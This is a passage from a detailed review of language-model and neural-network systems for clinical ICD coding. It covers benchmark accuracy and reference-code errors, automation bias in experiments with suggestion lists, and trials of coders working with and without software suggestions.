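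Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, likewise found that near misses in the code hierarchy make up a substantial share of language models' errors. Exact matching counts a near miss as two errors, a wrong code and a missing one. A near miss may be more useful to a reviewer than a wild guess, since the right code is probably on the same page of the classification, but it may also be harder to spot.

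The model that Cook and colleagues trained on artificial notes had high recall but lower precision. On 100 notes with expert-checked codes, it found 86% of the correct codes, but only 32% of the codes it proposed were correct. At those rates, a patient with 8 correct codes would get a list of about 22 codes, 7 right and 15 wrong. The coder would rarely have to search for a missing code but would reject about two suggestions for every one accepted.

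The experts' method probably affected both figures, because they only approved or rejected codes that an automatic process had already attached to each note. Any correct code that the process overlooked stayed out of the reference standard. Suggesting such a code lowered the model's precision, while missing it did not lower recall. True precision may therefore be higher than 32%, and true recall lower than 86%.

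### Frequent and rare codes

About three quarters of the codes in MIMIC-IV appear no more than ten times in the training records. Cheng and colleagues report that their network's micro-F1 was 0.659 for codes with more than 500 training examples, 0.426 for those with 51 to 100, and 0.204 for those with 10 or fewer. The last figure is still much higher than the 0.023 that an older network scored in the same test.

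The macro average depends heavily on whether the test includes rare codes. PLM-ICD has a macro-F1 of 0.237 on MIMIC-IV in the paper by Wang and colleagues and 0.049 in the one by Cheng and colleagues, though its micro-F1 is nearly the same in both. This is probably mainly because Wang's team dropped every code with fewer than ten training examples. Even a "full" code set varies with the release of the data. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) uses an earlier release of MIMIC-IV that has 16,155 codes.

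Language models depend less on the hospital's past records, because they can look codes up. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* compares several systems on 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, chosen so that rare codes were well represented. "Rare" here means up to 100 examples in the training records, and "common" means more than 1,000. CodeSeeker is a system that takes a language model through the coder's four steps in a fixed order. The "free agent" is a language model that decides for itself when to search the index, check an entry or read the guidelines. The figures are micro-F1:

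| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| CodeSeeker with GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Free agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Free agent with GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 scores more than twice as high as PLM-ICD on rare codes, which weakens the usual claim that rare codes must go to a person. Much of the gain comes from tools, since the free agent's score on rare codes roughly halves without them.

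The fixed steps that helped with rare codes failed almost completely on injury and external-cause codes. A patient who breaks a wrist falling at home, for example, needs a code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. On 153 summaries with such codes, CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on them, while the free agent with the same model scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Most of the codes the free agents missed had never come up in their searches. The place code is especially easy to overlook because the guidelines require it even when the note doesn't draw attention to it.

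Looking codes up did not stop the free agents from over-coding either. Depending on the model, only 36% to 56% of the codes they submitted were correct. They could not invent codes, because they could submit only those that a search had returned. They had looked up and checked most of their wrong codes before submitting them. Deciding whether a condition belonged on the bill was harder for them than finding its code.

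Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are among the newest general models with published scores on this task, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model would probably do better, but how much better is unknown. Better software cannot remove the part of the remaining error that comes from the reference codes.

### The codes that count as correct

A benchmark score measures agreement with the codes that the original coders assigned, including their mistakes. Dong and colleagues cite an average accuracy of about 83% for coding in the UK. In Scotland's assessment for 2019–20, coders recorded the main condition correctly in 92.5% of cases for the three-character category and 88.8% for the four-character code. Even there, under-coding affected around 20% of common conditions.

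Such errors limit what any program can score. If coders get 83% of codes right and each mistake replaces a correct code with a wrong one, a perfect program would have a precision and recall of only 0.83. The limit is lower for exact match. If the Scottish figure of 88.8% held for each of 8 codes independently, even human coders would get the whole set right for only 39% of patients, and a perfect program could match their sets no more often than that.

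Omissions can instead lower measured precision. If the coder recorded only 6 of our patient's 8 conditions and the program lists all 8, the program's recall is 1 but its precision is 0.75, because the two codes the coder forgot count as wrong. A program that has learned to leave out the same two conditions gets a perfect score. Errors in the reference standard can thus lower the scores of good software and raise those of software that copies the coders' habits.

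*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's score depends on the reference codes. The study used stays from MIMIC-III, the same hospital's older collection, that a second group of coders had recoded from scratch. The old and new codes overlapped by only 37% on average. PLM-ICD's precision at 8 was 78% against the hospital's codes (6.2 of its first 8 codes correct) and 55% against the new ones (4.4 of 8).

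The 37% surely understates how often two coders would agree if they used the same classification and the same instructions. The second group worked in ICD-10, and a program converted their codes to the older ICD-9. Only about a quarter of the US ICD-9 codes have an exact equivalent in ICD-10-CM, so some of the disagreement must come from the conversion. The second group also assigned fewer codes, about 12 per stay compared with about 18. Still, the example shows that a network's measured precision can fall by 23 percentage points when different people assign the reference codes.

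Li and colleagues also had two medical graduates check 150 MIMIC-IV summaries for evidence supporting the hospital's codes. On average, about 7% of a patient's codes had no support in the text. The code for a history of smoking was often among them. Li and colleagues attribute most of these cases to coding errors, but the coders had the whole record and may have seen evidence elsewhere, such as in a nurse's admission form that the benchmark does not include. Either way, software that reads only the summary can get such a code right only by guessing.

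The two graduates often disagreed about which words supported a code. In a check on 13 summaries, they worked from the same codes, but the words they chose matched with an F1 of only 0.53.

These problems do not fully account for the software's errors. If coders are right about 83% of the time, a micro-F1 of 0.60 leaves a large gap attributable to the software. If agreement on a full set of codes is closer to what the recoded stays suggest, that gap is much smaller. Researchers could find out which is true by having several coders code the same stays independently and then agree on the answers, but that is expensive.

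Most of the evidence also comes from one hospital. According to *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020), most automatic coding systems up to then were trained and tested on MIMIC-III, which holds intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. Scores can drop elsewhere, as they did when a Taiwanese team tried its model at a second hospital. Yuan and colleagues have released a set of outpatient notes, each annotated with ICD-10 codes by two experts, partly to make up for MIMIC's incomplete evidence and bias towards inpatients.

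## Laboratory studies of suggestion lists: how accuracy turns into trust

A benchmark counts the correct codes on a list, but the codes on the bill also depend on how people use the list. They may pick the right entry, settle for a similar one, or fail to notice that the right one is missing. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied these behaviours by deliberately making a list worse and logging what its users did. Their participants labelled medical terms rather than coding hospital stays, but both tasks involve choosing from a huge vocabulary with help from software.

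### Ten suggested labels for each term

The participants were 18 clinicians from nine US medical institutions. Four had graduated from medical school and 14 were in their third or fourth year. They read sections of hospital notes, marked each medical term, and gave it a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This can be difficult because terms are often ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. In two of the three groups, marking a term brought up ten suggested labels. The clinician could pick one or search the vocabulary.

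Five clinicians had no list, six had the standard list, and seven had a weakened one. The standard list held a correct label for 83% of terms. To weaken it, the researchers removed the correct label for a quarter of the terms that did not match a vocabulary entry word for word and left its plausible neighbours in place, which cut the figure to 73%. Everyone first practised on eight snippets and saw the right answers. The lists lacked a correct label about as often during practice as in the test, so the clinicians could learn how far to rely on them.

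The median clinician took 3 seconds to label a term with either list and 6 seconds without one. Clinicians with the standard list also labelled 12% more terms than those with no list, perhaps because they tired less. Their median recall, here the share of terms that they both marked and labelled correctly, was 80%, compared with 76% for those with no list, but that difference could be due to chance.

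The search rates are more informative. Here, a term is easy if both lists contained a correct label, and hard if even the standard list contained none.

| Share of terms for which clinicians searched beyond the list | Easy terms | Hard terms | Terms whose label the researchers removed from the weakened list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Weakened list | 17% | 82% | 73% |

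Both groups mostly searched when they needed to. A list that failed on hard terms did little harm to recall on those terms, which had a median of 48% to 49% with a list and 52% without.

Removing labels from the list did much more damage. Clinicians with the weakened list searched for 73% of the affected terms, significantly less often than for the hard ones. Their average recall was 53%, against 76% in the other two groups. Some decided that the vocabulary had no label for "diastolic CHF", a kind of heart failure. Others labelled "echo" as ultrasonography when a search would have found echocardiogram. If they had matched the other groups' recall on the terms they searched for and missed all the rest, their recall would have been 0.73 × 76%, or about 55%. The missing searches could therefore account for nearly all of the drop in recall.

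### Why average recall does not predict trust

The clinicians seem to have learned which kinds of term the list handled well and trusted it more on those. On easy terms, the two groups searched equally often, although one group's list was ten percentage points worse overall. When a label was missing from the list, clinicians searched less if the list would normally have included it.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let r be the recall of the list, a the chance that the user picks the correct label when it is there, s the chance that the user searches when it is missing, and b the chance that a search succeeds. Then:

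share of terms labelled correctly = r × a + (1 − r) × s × b

Suppose users choose the right term 95% of the time when it is on the list (a = 0.95) and find it 70% of the time when it is missing and they search for it (b = 0.70). With a recall of 0.80 and gaps that users can foresee, they search for 85% of the missing terms and get 88% of all terms right. With a recall of 0.82 but gaps that surprise them, they search for only 73% of the missing terms and get 87% right. The second list would need a recall of about 0.84 to match the first. A vendor could therefore raise its benchmark score and still leave coders with slightly worse results if the new version's mistakes were harder to predict.

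The experiment probably makes suggestion lists look better than they would be in hospital coding. The clinicians had already marked a term when the list appeared, so they knew that something needed a label. A coder usually gets one list for the whole record, and nothing on the screen shows when a condition is missing from it.

### Labels already filled in

In the second stage of the experiment, the same clinicians returned for about three hours each. Three worked without pre-filled labels. For the others, the software had already marked and labelled 76% of the terms, and the clinician could accept, change or delete each label. Clinicians had to click once to accept a label, so this was a milder arrangement than one in which a code stands unless somebody removes it. The software was right to mark all of these terms, but 15% of the labels were wrong. One group also saw whether the software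 had high or low confidence in each label. Another group also saw some marks on text that should not have been marked, such as the word "sister".

Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct pre-filled labels, and the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. Ten people accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. The screen showed the label's category, and one click opened its definition.

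Individuals differed widely in how often they accepted wrong labels. One clinician accepted 8% of them and another accepted 58%, even though the first had scored below average for their group in the earlier stage and the second above average. Levy and colleagues found no significant link between a person's earlier accuracy and their later trust in the software, so a hospital could not assume that its most accurate coders would be the least likely to accept wrong suggestions.

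The confidence flags made no noticeable difference, although labels flagged as high-confidence were right 90% of the time and those flagged as low-confidence 70%. Participants said they paid little attention to the flags, and a more prominent design might have worked better.

Pre-filling also made clinicians less likely to mark terms that the software had left unmarked. The median clinician with pre-filling marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without it. The 74% figure comes from only three people, so comparing each person with their own earlier work is more convincing. On comparable terms, the clinicians with pre-filling marked 12% fewer than in the first stage, while those without it marked 4% more. The gap was widest for terms of several words. For example, everyone without pre-filling marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart's right ventricle, but fewer than half of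 those with it did.

The clinicians did not notice the change. In the exit survey, everyone who had pre-filling said it made the remaining terms easier to mark. One wrote that they had made sure to double-check for unmarked parts, but the share of the remaining terms they marked had dropped from 63% to 37%.

Overall recall was still slightly higher with pre-filling, because the software had already found most of the terms. That might be a good trade for a hospital that only wants a complete bill, but it is a worse one if the hospital later trains a new model on the reviewed records. Levy and colleagues warn that such a model would learn the earlier model's omissions as if a person had confirmed them.

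The time savings were smaller than the participants believed. A correct pre-filled label saved about 2 seconds, and a wrong one added about 5. At those rates, pre-filling stops saving labelling time once about 29% of the labels are wrong. At the experiment's 15% error rate, it saved about one second per label. The fastest workers tended to make the most errors.

This small study used students and software from around 2020, and mistakes had no consequences. Current models would make fewer errors, but reviewers may also be less likely to expect them, and the clinicians searched less when they did not expect a gap. Levy and colleagues suggest withholding the pre-filled labels until a person has gone through the note unaided. They did not test this, and it would lose much of the time saved.

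### Wrong entries and missing entries

Low recall leads mainly to missed codes. Low precision wastes the reviewer's time, and it may also lead to wrong codes on the bill or cause the reviewer to stop reading the suggestions.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme users. An ideal expert picks the right answer whenever it is on the list, so wrong entries do no harm. A guesser picks an entry at random, so every extra entry lowers the chance of being right. If a list of ten contains the right answer 83% of the time, the expert would be right 83% of the time and the guesser 8.3%. Real reviewers are somewhere in between. In Levy's experiment, clinicians who saw marks on irrelevant text spent about 5 seconds on each mark and kept a third of them. In the examples the researchers describe, no one in the other groups had marked that text.

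Those seconds add up when a model suggests many wrong codes. The model that Cook and colleagues trained proposed about two wrong codes for every correct one, and checking a diagnosis against the record surely takes longer than 5 seconds. Experts who reviewed its output said that it often captured the right clinical meaning even when the exact code was wrong. Cook and colleagues think such a list could still help people decide, but they want better precision to reduce the burden of review. They did not measure how long review took.

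The evidence that poor precision makes people ignore suggestions is indirect. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, even though it did better than human forecasters, and evidence that people who underestimate a system may ignore its recommendations. But in Levy's experiment, the irrelevant marks did not make clinicians more careful: those who saw them accepted 20% of the wrong labels, about the same as the others. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which presents a coding system made of several language-model agents, leaves the question of how much information is too much for coders to future research.

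A list can also reduce omissions if it contains the codes that people tend to forget. The University of Glasgow reports that in tests of CliniCoCo, the Chinese system with adjustable thresholds, coders corrected missing codes about three times as well as they did by hand. Whether a list causes or prevents omissions depends on whether it leaves out the same codes the coder would.

### Accuracy that people are told and accuracy that they see

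Vendors usually advertise a single accuracy figure. GAO, the US government's audit office, quotes one developer's claim that its coding software was more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital health system. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran three online experiments with about 3,800 participants to test how such figures affect people.

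The participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy beforehand, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases, participants saw how many they and the model had each got right. The model's score was always 80%.

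Before that screen, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the other participants did. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

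In the second experiment, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. Participants who saw the perfect score still trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. Among those who saw 55%, this difference disappeared. The third experiment varied both the stated and the observed accuracy, then showed everyone identical predictions. Observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated figure, but participants still trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 50%. An accuracy claim therefore matters most before people have any experience of the software. Seeing the software perform poorly can largely cancel the claim's effect, but only if people find out about the errors.

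The wording of an accuracy claim can matter too. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with help from a model. Any statement of the model's accuracy made them trust it more, even a claimed 50%, which is chance level for two possible answers. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. The finding is not entirely consistent across studies. In a similar task in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not raise trust significantly.

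Correcting a model may itself reduce trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than people who only watched, whether or not its accuracy changed. Coders correct suggestions all day, so they might come to trust accurate software too little.

These participants were not experts, and in the speed-dating experiments they saw an exact score after 20 cases. Coders rarely get one. They know about the wrong suggestions they catch, but usually learn about the ones they accepted only if an auditor or the payer objects. If a program makes ten errors and the coder catches six, it will seem to the coder to have made only six, so the software will seem better to coders who check less carefully.

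### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

A top-10 list has ten entries whatever probabilities the model assigns to them. Conformal prediction lets the length vary. Developers take cases with known answers, score each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and choose a cut-off from these scores. With 1,000 cases and a tolerance for missing the right answer 10% of the time, the cut-off is the 901st-lowest score. For a new case, the list includes every answer whose score is below the cut-off. The list will then contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones.

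*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared these lists with fixed ones in a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 had the model's top three answers, and 50 had a list of varying length. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often and told participants how often that was. The varying lists averaged 1.7 to 2.5 entries.

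People were more accurate with varying lists than with fixed ones in all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with varying lists and 55.4% with a fixed list of the top three. When the researchers lengthened the varying lists from an average of 2.5 entries to 2.8 for a new group, accuracy was only 56.9%. The benefit was greatest when the list had a single entry. Speed showed no consistent pattern, perhaps because people also need time to read the list and think about it.

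People's trust also seems to have matched the lists' accuracy more closely when the lists varied in length. For the photos, both kinds of list contained the right answer about 94% of the time, and people chose from the varying lists 95% of the time and from the fixed ones 97%. For emotions, the right answer was on the list 92% of the time, and people chose from the varying lists 92% of the time and from the fixed ones 94%. These differences are small, and Cresswell and colleagues did not test them for significance. Still, a change in length is hard to miss, whereas Levy's participants could ignore a confidence flag.

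Even when a list improved people's decisions, the model alone was sometimes more accurate. For emotions, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, well above what people achieved with either list. For the photos, people with a list beat the model, though the list could make them less accurate on objects that the model recognised badly.

Applying the method to diagnosis codes would be harder. The participants chose one answer from 10 or 20 and needed no special knowledge, while a coder needs several codes out of tens of thousands. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the lists can contain the right code 90% of the time overall but rarely for an uncommon disease. The guarantee can also fail after the yearly code update or at a new hospital, because the new cases no longer resemble the old ones. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the lists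 can become impractically long, and proposes fixing the length and letting the stated reliability vary. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not settle how a person should best use such a list.

### What coders and clinicians say about trust

The share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to American Medical Association surveys cited by GAO. When researchers ask what makes a suggestion trustworthy, people usually mention evidence for it and agreement with their own judgement.

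The most relevant answers come from coders in China. *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows passages from the record alongside each suggested code. The coders said that seeing these passages made them trust the system more. When the evidence was wrong, they could see why and were more tolerant of the mistake.

You and colleagues also had two novice and two intermediate coders code the same 100 records three times, three weeks apart: once alone, once with plain suggestions from another model, and once with MKE-Coder's codes and evidence. Two senior coders supplied the reference codes. With MKE-Coder, the novices were 8.7% more accurate than alone and the intermediates 3.4%. Compared with plain suggestions, the gains were 6.7% and 3.3%, so plain suggestions had hardly helped the intermediates. The evidence may not explain all of MKE-Coder's advantage, because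 it was also the more accurate model. Four coders is also a very small sample.

The intermediate coders judged that nearly half of the sets of evidence fully supported their code and that only 4% were useless. You and colleagues say that full support lets a coder trust the code and skip the rest of the record. The time savings come from skipping the rest, which is risky because a passage that proves one code doesn't show whether the software missed another condition. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of explanations in ICD coding, warns that explanations can cause too much trust as well as too little.

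Showing coders the evidence for a suggestion does not make up for poor accuracy. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital trial in Taiwan, found that coders were least satisfied with the model that highlighted key words. That model was also by far the least accurate, with an F1 of 0.22 on the trial's records, compared with 0.75 for the model coders liked best. An earlier experiment, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), found that a model's accuracy affected trust more than the faithfulness of its explanations did.

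The share of records that the Taiwanese coders completed with AI rose from 37% in the first month to 91% in the third. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of growing familiarity and trust. But the coders worked with or without AI on an assigned weekly rotation, so the schedule may explain part of the rise. One coder close to retirement refused to use the AI interface and left the trial.

Doctors using other kinds of medical AI give similar reasons. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a set of interviews about software that sorts chest X-rays, doctors gained confidence when the output matched their own reading. One also wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and the standard used to measure them. The standard matters because a coding model's precision can drop by more than 20 percentage points when different people assign the reference codes. Agreement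 with one's own reading is weaker evidence, because a coder and a model may make the same mistake.

Clinicians are aware that they could rely on software too much. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 people in acute care, and 79% saw over-reliance as a risk to patients. The same share said understanding the output increased their trust. Three quarters would trust AI for stable patients on a ward, but 44% would for critically ill patients in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* surveyed eye doctors in Switzerland, of whom 88% said they reviewed AI output critically and 12% trusted it as much as they trusted colleagues.

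Levy's results suggest that such answers are partly right. The median clinician in that experiment corrected about five in six of the wrong pre-filled labels, so most could fairly have claimed to review the output critically. But they missed conditions in text that the software had left unmarked. People can't report conditions they didn't notice, so surveys will probably miss these omissions even when people answer honestly. To find them, a hospital would have to compare how many correct codes its coders add without a prompt before and after the software arrives.

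## Trials of coders working with and without suggestions

Much of the evidence on what happens when trained coders use coding software on real records comes from five studies from the US, Taiwan, China and Scandinavia. The studies compared coders who saw the software's suggestions with coders who did not, so they can show whether suggestions help coders. Only two also scored the software alone on the same records, which is necessary to find out whether coders improve the software's codes.

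### An early comparison at the Cleveland Clinic

The oldest of the five studies dates from 2013, when US hospitals still used ICD-9. The AHIMA Foundation, linked to the US coders' association, ran it with the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group. Twelve qualified coders, six with the software and six without, coded 25 complex inpatient cases with an average stay of 16 days.

The coders who used the software took 22% less time per record, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-assisted coding adds speed without loss of accuracy*. Healthcare Innovation's *AHIMA Study* (2013) likewise reports faster coding with no loss of accuracy. The Cleveland Clinic requires its coders to be 95% accurate, so the software had little room to improve their accuracy.

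Each group had only six people, so one or two unusually fast coders could account for much of the time difference. ACDIS's *AHIMA study finds CAC successes* notes that the hospital had had the software for only several weeks when the first phase began. The coders were therefore still new to it. 3M, which sold coding software, funded the study.

"Accuracy" could also mean several things at the time. A 3M marketing manager told the trade magazine For The Record that it might refer to the codes on the bill or to the codes the software suggested. Software could therefore suggest many wrong codes without making the bill less accurate, if coders removed them.

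### Accuracy gains in Taiwan and China

In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on records from National Taiwan University Hospital, where the 20 codes it ranked most likely included 87% of the correct diagnosis codes. They then tested it with eight coders on 60 discharge notes from another hospital, Far Eastern Memorial. Each coder first coded 10 cases unaided and then 5 different cases with the network's suggested codes. A ninth coder, the most experienced, supplied the reference standard.

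The coders' median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922. Their median time per case hardly changed, at 5 minutes 39 seconds without the codes and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. The individual results, in order of unaided F1, varied a great deal:

| Coder | F1 unaided | F1 with suggestions | Time unaided | Time with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.652 | 0.892 | 5:23 | 3:53 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.978 | 6:23 | 5:18 |
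| 1 | 0.801 | 0.893 | 7:49 | 5:11 |
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.838 | 5:45 | 5:25 |
| 8 | 0.848 | 0.827 | 5:33 | 6:43 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 5:02 | 7:32 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 8:19 | 6:01 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.951 | 4:57 | 6:16 |

Six coders scored higher with suggestions and two scored slightly lower, including the one who had scored highest unaided. The two with the lowest unaided scores account for about two thirds of the total gain. Suggestions may well help weaker coders most, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because a low score on 10 cases is partly bad luck and the next score tends to be closer to the average. Practice may also have helped, since everyone did the unaided cases first. Each score with suggestions comes from only 5 cases.

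Chen and colleagues report that the gain in F1 was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the result was borderline. Their test ranks the eight changes by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. The two losses were the smallest and third-smallest changes. If gains and losses were equally likely, 14 of the 256 possible patterns of gains and losses would be at least this lopsided, which gives an exact p-value of 0.055.

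Five coders were faster with the suggestions and three were slower. Chen and colleagues think the coders were not yet used to the tool and the cases were fairly simple. The coders said a case normally took them 20 to 40 minutes, but none averaged more than 8 minutes 19 seconds in the test, so there was less time to save. Chen and colleagues also state that the platform cuts coding from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds, but 30 seconds is the time the network needs to make a prediction and does not include the coder's review. Five of the eight coders said they would use the system in their work.

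The accuracy gains were larger in the test of CliniCoCo, the Chinese system with adjustable thresholds. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the same 10 records to nine coders from a hospital in Jiangsu province. Some coders used the full system, some saw plain suggestions, and the rest had no help. Senior coders had an F1 of 0.93 with the full system and 0.72 without help. Interns with less than a year's experience improved most, and their recall and precision were both about 25 percentage points higher.

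With either kind of help, coders took 10 to 12 minutes per case, 30% to 40% less than without help. They were slightly slower with the full system than with plain suggestions. Gao and colleagues think adjusting the system's settings took the extra time.

However, each person worked in only one of the three arrangements, so the figures compare different people. The nine coders were spread over three levels of experience and three arrangements, an average of one person per combination. If the senior coder with the full system happened to be better than the one without help, the difference would look like a benefit from the software.

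The test also suited the software. It used records restricted to 100 codes, and the researchers had put errors into the diagnosis lists, making some diagnoses vaguer, replacing others with wrong ones and deleting some. The software had learned from records with the same kinds of error. On the cases with errors, unaided coders were about half as accurate as coders with the full system. Such errors do occur in practice, and Gao and colleagues cite a national survey from 2020 that put the accuracy of diagnosis coding in Chinese hospitals at about 67%.

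In interviews afterwards, the coders tended to want a lower threshold, so that the software would show more codes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the coders did not fully trust the software and wanted to do fewer searches of their own. These coders, at least, seemed willing to accept a few extra wrong suggestions in exchange for better recall.

### Long and short notes in Norway and Sweden

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether suggestions save time, so Chomutare and colleagues tested whether note length explained the difference. They used Easy-ICD, the Norwegian tool that offers five to seven codes per note. Of more than 100 people invited, 17 enrolled and 15 provided complete data. Most were experienced coders, and each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries online, for a total of 300. The first 10 notes averaged 307 words and the last 10 averaged 166.

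Nine participants coded the long notes unaided and then the short ones with Easy-ICD. The other six coded the long notes with Easy-ICD and the short ones unaided.

| | Without Easy-ICD | With Easy-ICD |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, long notes | 270 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Median time, short notes | 102 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Accuracy, long notes | 62% (56 of 90) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Accuracy, short notes | 60% (36 of 60) | 70% (63 of 90) |

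Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds on long notes, with a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 164. On short notes, people with the tool were about 11 seconds slower, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains in accuracy were not statistically significant for either long or short notes. The interval for long notes runs from 11 percentage points worse with the tool to 20 points better, and the interval for short notes runs from 5 points worse to 26 points better. The trial was too small to rule out either a modest loss of accuracy or a large gain.

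The website assigned participants to the two groups alternately, although the researchers call the trial randomised. Alternation can be fair if nobody knows whose turn it is, and here participants did not learn their group until they started. But six of the nine people in the first group were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in the second, and all the notes were in Swedish. Most Norwegians can read Swedish, but they may read it more slowly. On the long notes, the trial therefore mainly compared Norwegians without the tool to Swedes with it. Proper randomisation could also have produced such an imbalance with only 15 people.

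A crossover trial normally avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Chomutare and colleagues planned to do this in their protocol, published in 2024 during recruitment. But in the trial, all the long notes came before the short ones, so a person's two times were not comparable. The researchers therefore analysed the long and short notes separately, as if different people had coded them. Any difference in speed between the groups of coders then looks like an effect of the tool.

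The two groups do seem to have differed in speed, because the mostly Swedish group was faster on both sets of notes, with the tool and without it. The median time with the tool was 148 seconds shorter on long notes and 17 seconds longer on short ones. As a rough correction, averaging the two comparisons cancels out any constant gap between the groups and leaves a saving of about 65 seconds per note. The tool probably saved time, but the trial is weak evidence that the saving was limited to long notes.

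The p-value for long notes, below 0.001, also overstates the certainty, because the analysis treats the 150 coded notes as independent. Each coder coded ten of them, and a slow coder tends to be slow on all ten. The planned sample was up to 30 participants, but recruitment was slow and the money ran out. Some coders reportedly feared that AI would take their jobs, so those who volunteered may have been unusually keen on new technology.

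Easy-ICD covers only diseases of the digestive system, whose codes begin with K. Its language model learned 415 of these codes from the records of a gastrointestinal department in Stockholm. The researchers told participants to use other codes only if no K-code was appropriate. In ordinary work, coders also need codes from other chapters, for example when a patient with gallstones has diabetes. The model's top five suggestions had an F1 of 0.88 on test records, far higher than neural networks reach on full code sets. Restricting the task to K-codes made the suggestions better, but it also made unaided coding easier, so the benefit in ordinary work could be larger or smaller.

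Even with so few codes to choose from, unaided participants were right only about 60% of the time. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, because one senior coder set the reference standard, discussing difficult cases with a colleague. The protocol describes two coders working independently and then settling their differences.

The protocol also included an analysis of how often participants adopted wrong suggestions. The website recorded every suggestion and whether the participant accepted, changed or ignored it, but the published results omit this analysis, which would have provided rare evidence on automation bias in coders. Participants rated the suggestions for 55 of the 150 notes they coded with the tool, giving an average of 4.0 stars out of 5 for long notes and 3.7 for short ones.

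### Thirteen weeks of routine work in Taiwan

The hospital trial in Taiwan by Dai and colleagues was far larger than the others and took place during ordinary work. Eleven coders at a medical centre in Kaohsiung enrolled in October 2024, and one withdrew. Each week, a schedule assigned every coder to work without AI or with one of three models. These were HAN, an older network that highlights key words, and two language models trained on medical text, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral. The coders knew whether they had AI but not which model it was. They coded 12,455 discharge summaries in 13 weeks, of which 10,688 passed the researchers' quality checks.

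Coding was faster with each of the three models than without AI (p < 0.001 for each). PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and then HAN. The article's text does not state the size of the savings.

The order is odd because the models' accuracy does not explain it. On the trial's records, PubMedGPT-2 had an F1 of 0.53, well below BioMistral's. HAN did even worse, finding only 17% of the codes the coders entered, and only a third of its suggestions matched theirs. A coder with such a list would have to reject most of it and still find most of the codes unaided. It is hard to see how that would save time, unless the highlighted words helped.

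Timing may be part of the explanation, because the share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 80% in November and 91% in December. A balanced schedule would have kept it near 75%, since three of the four arrangements included AI. If the workload was steady, about two thirds of the unaided cases date from October. The trial therefore partly compares October with the next two months, and anything else that made coding faster in November and December, such as easier cases or changes in staffing, would look like a benefit of AI.

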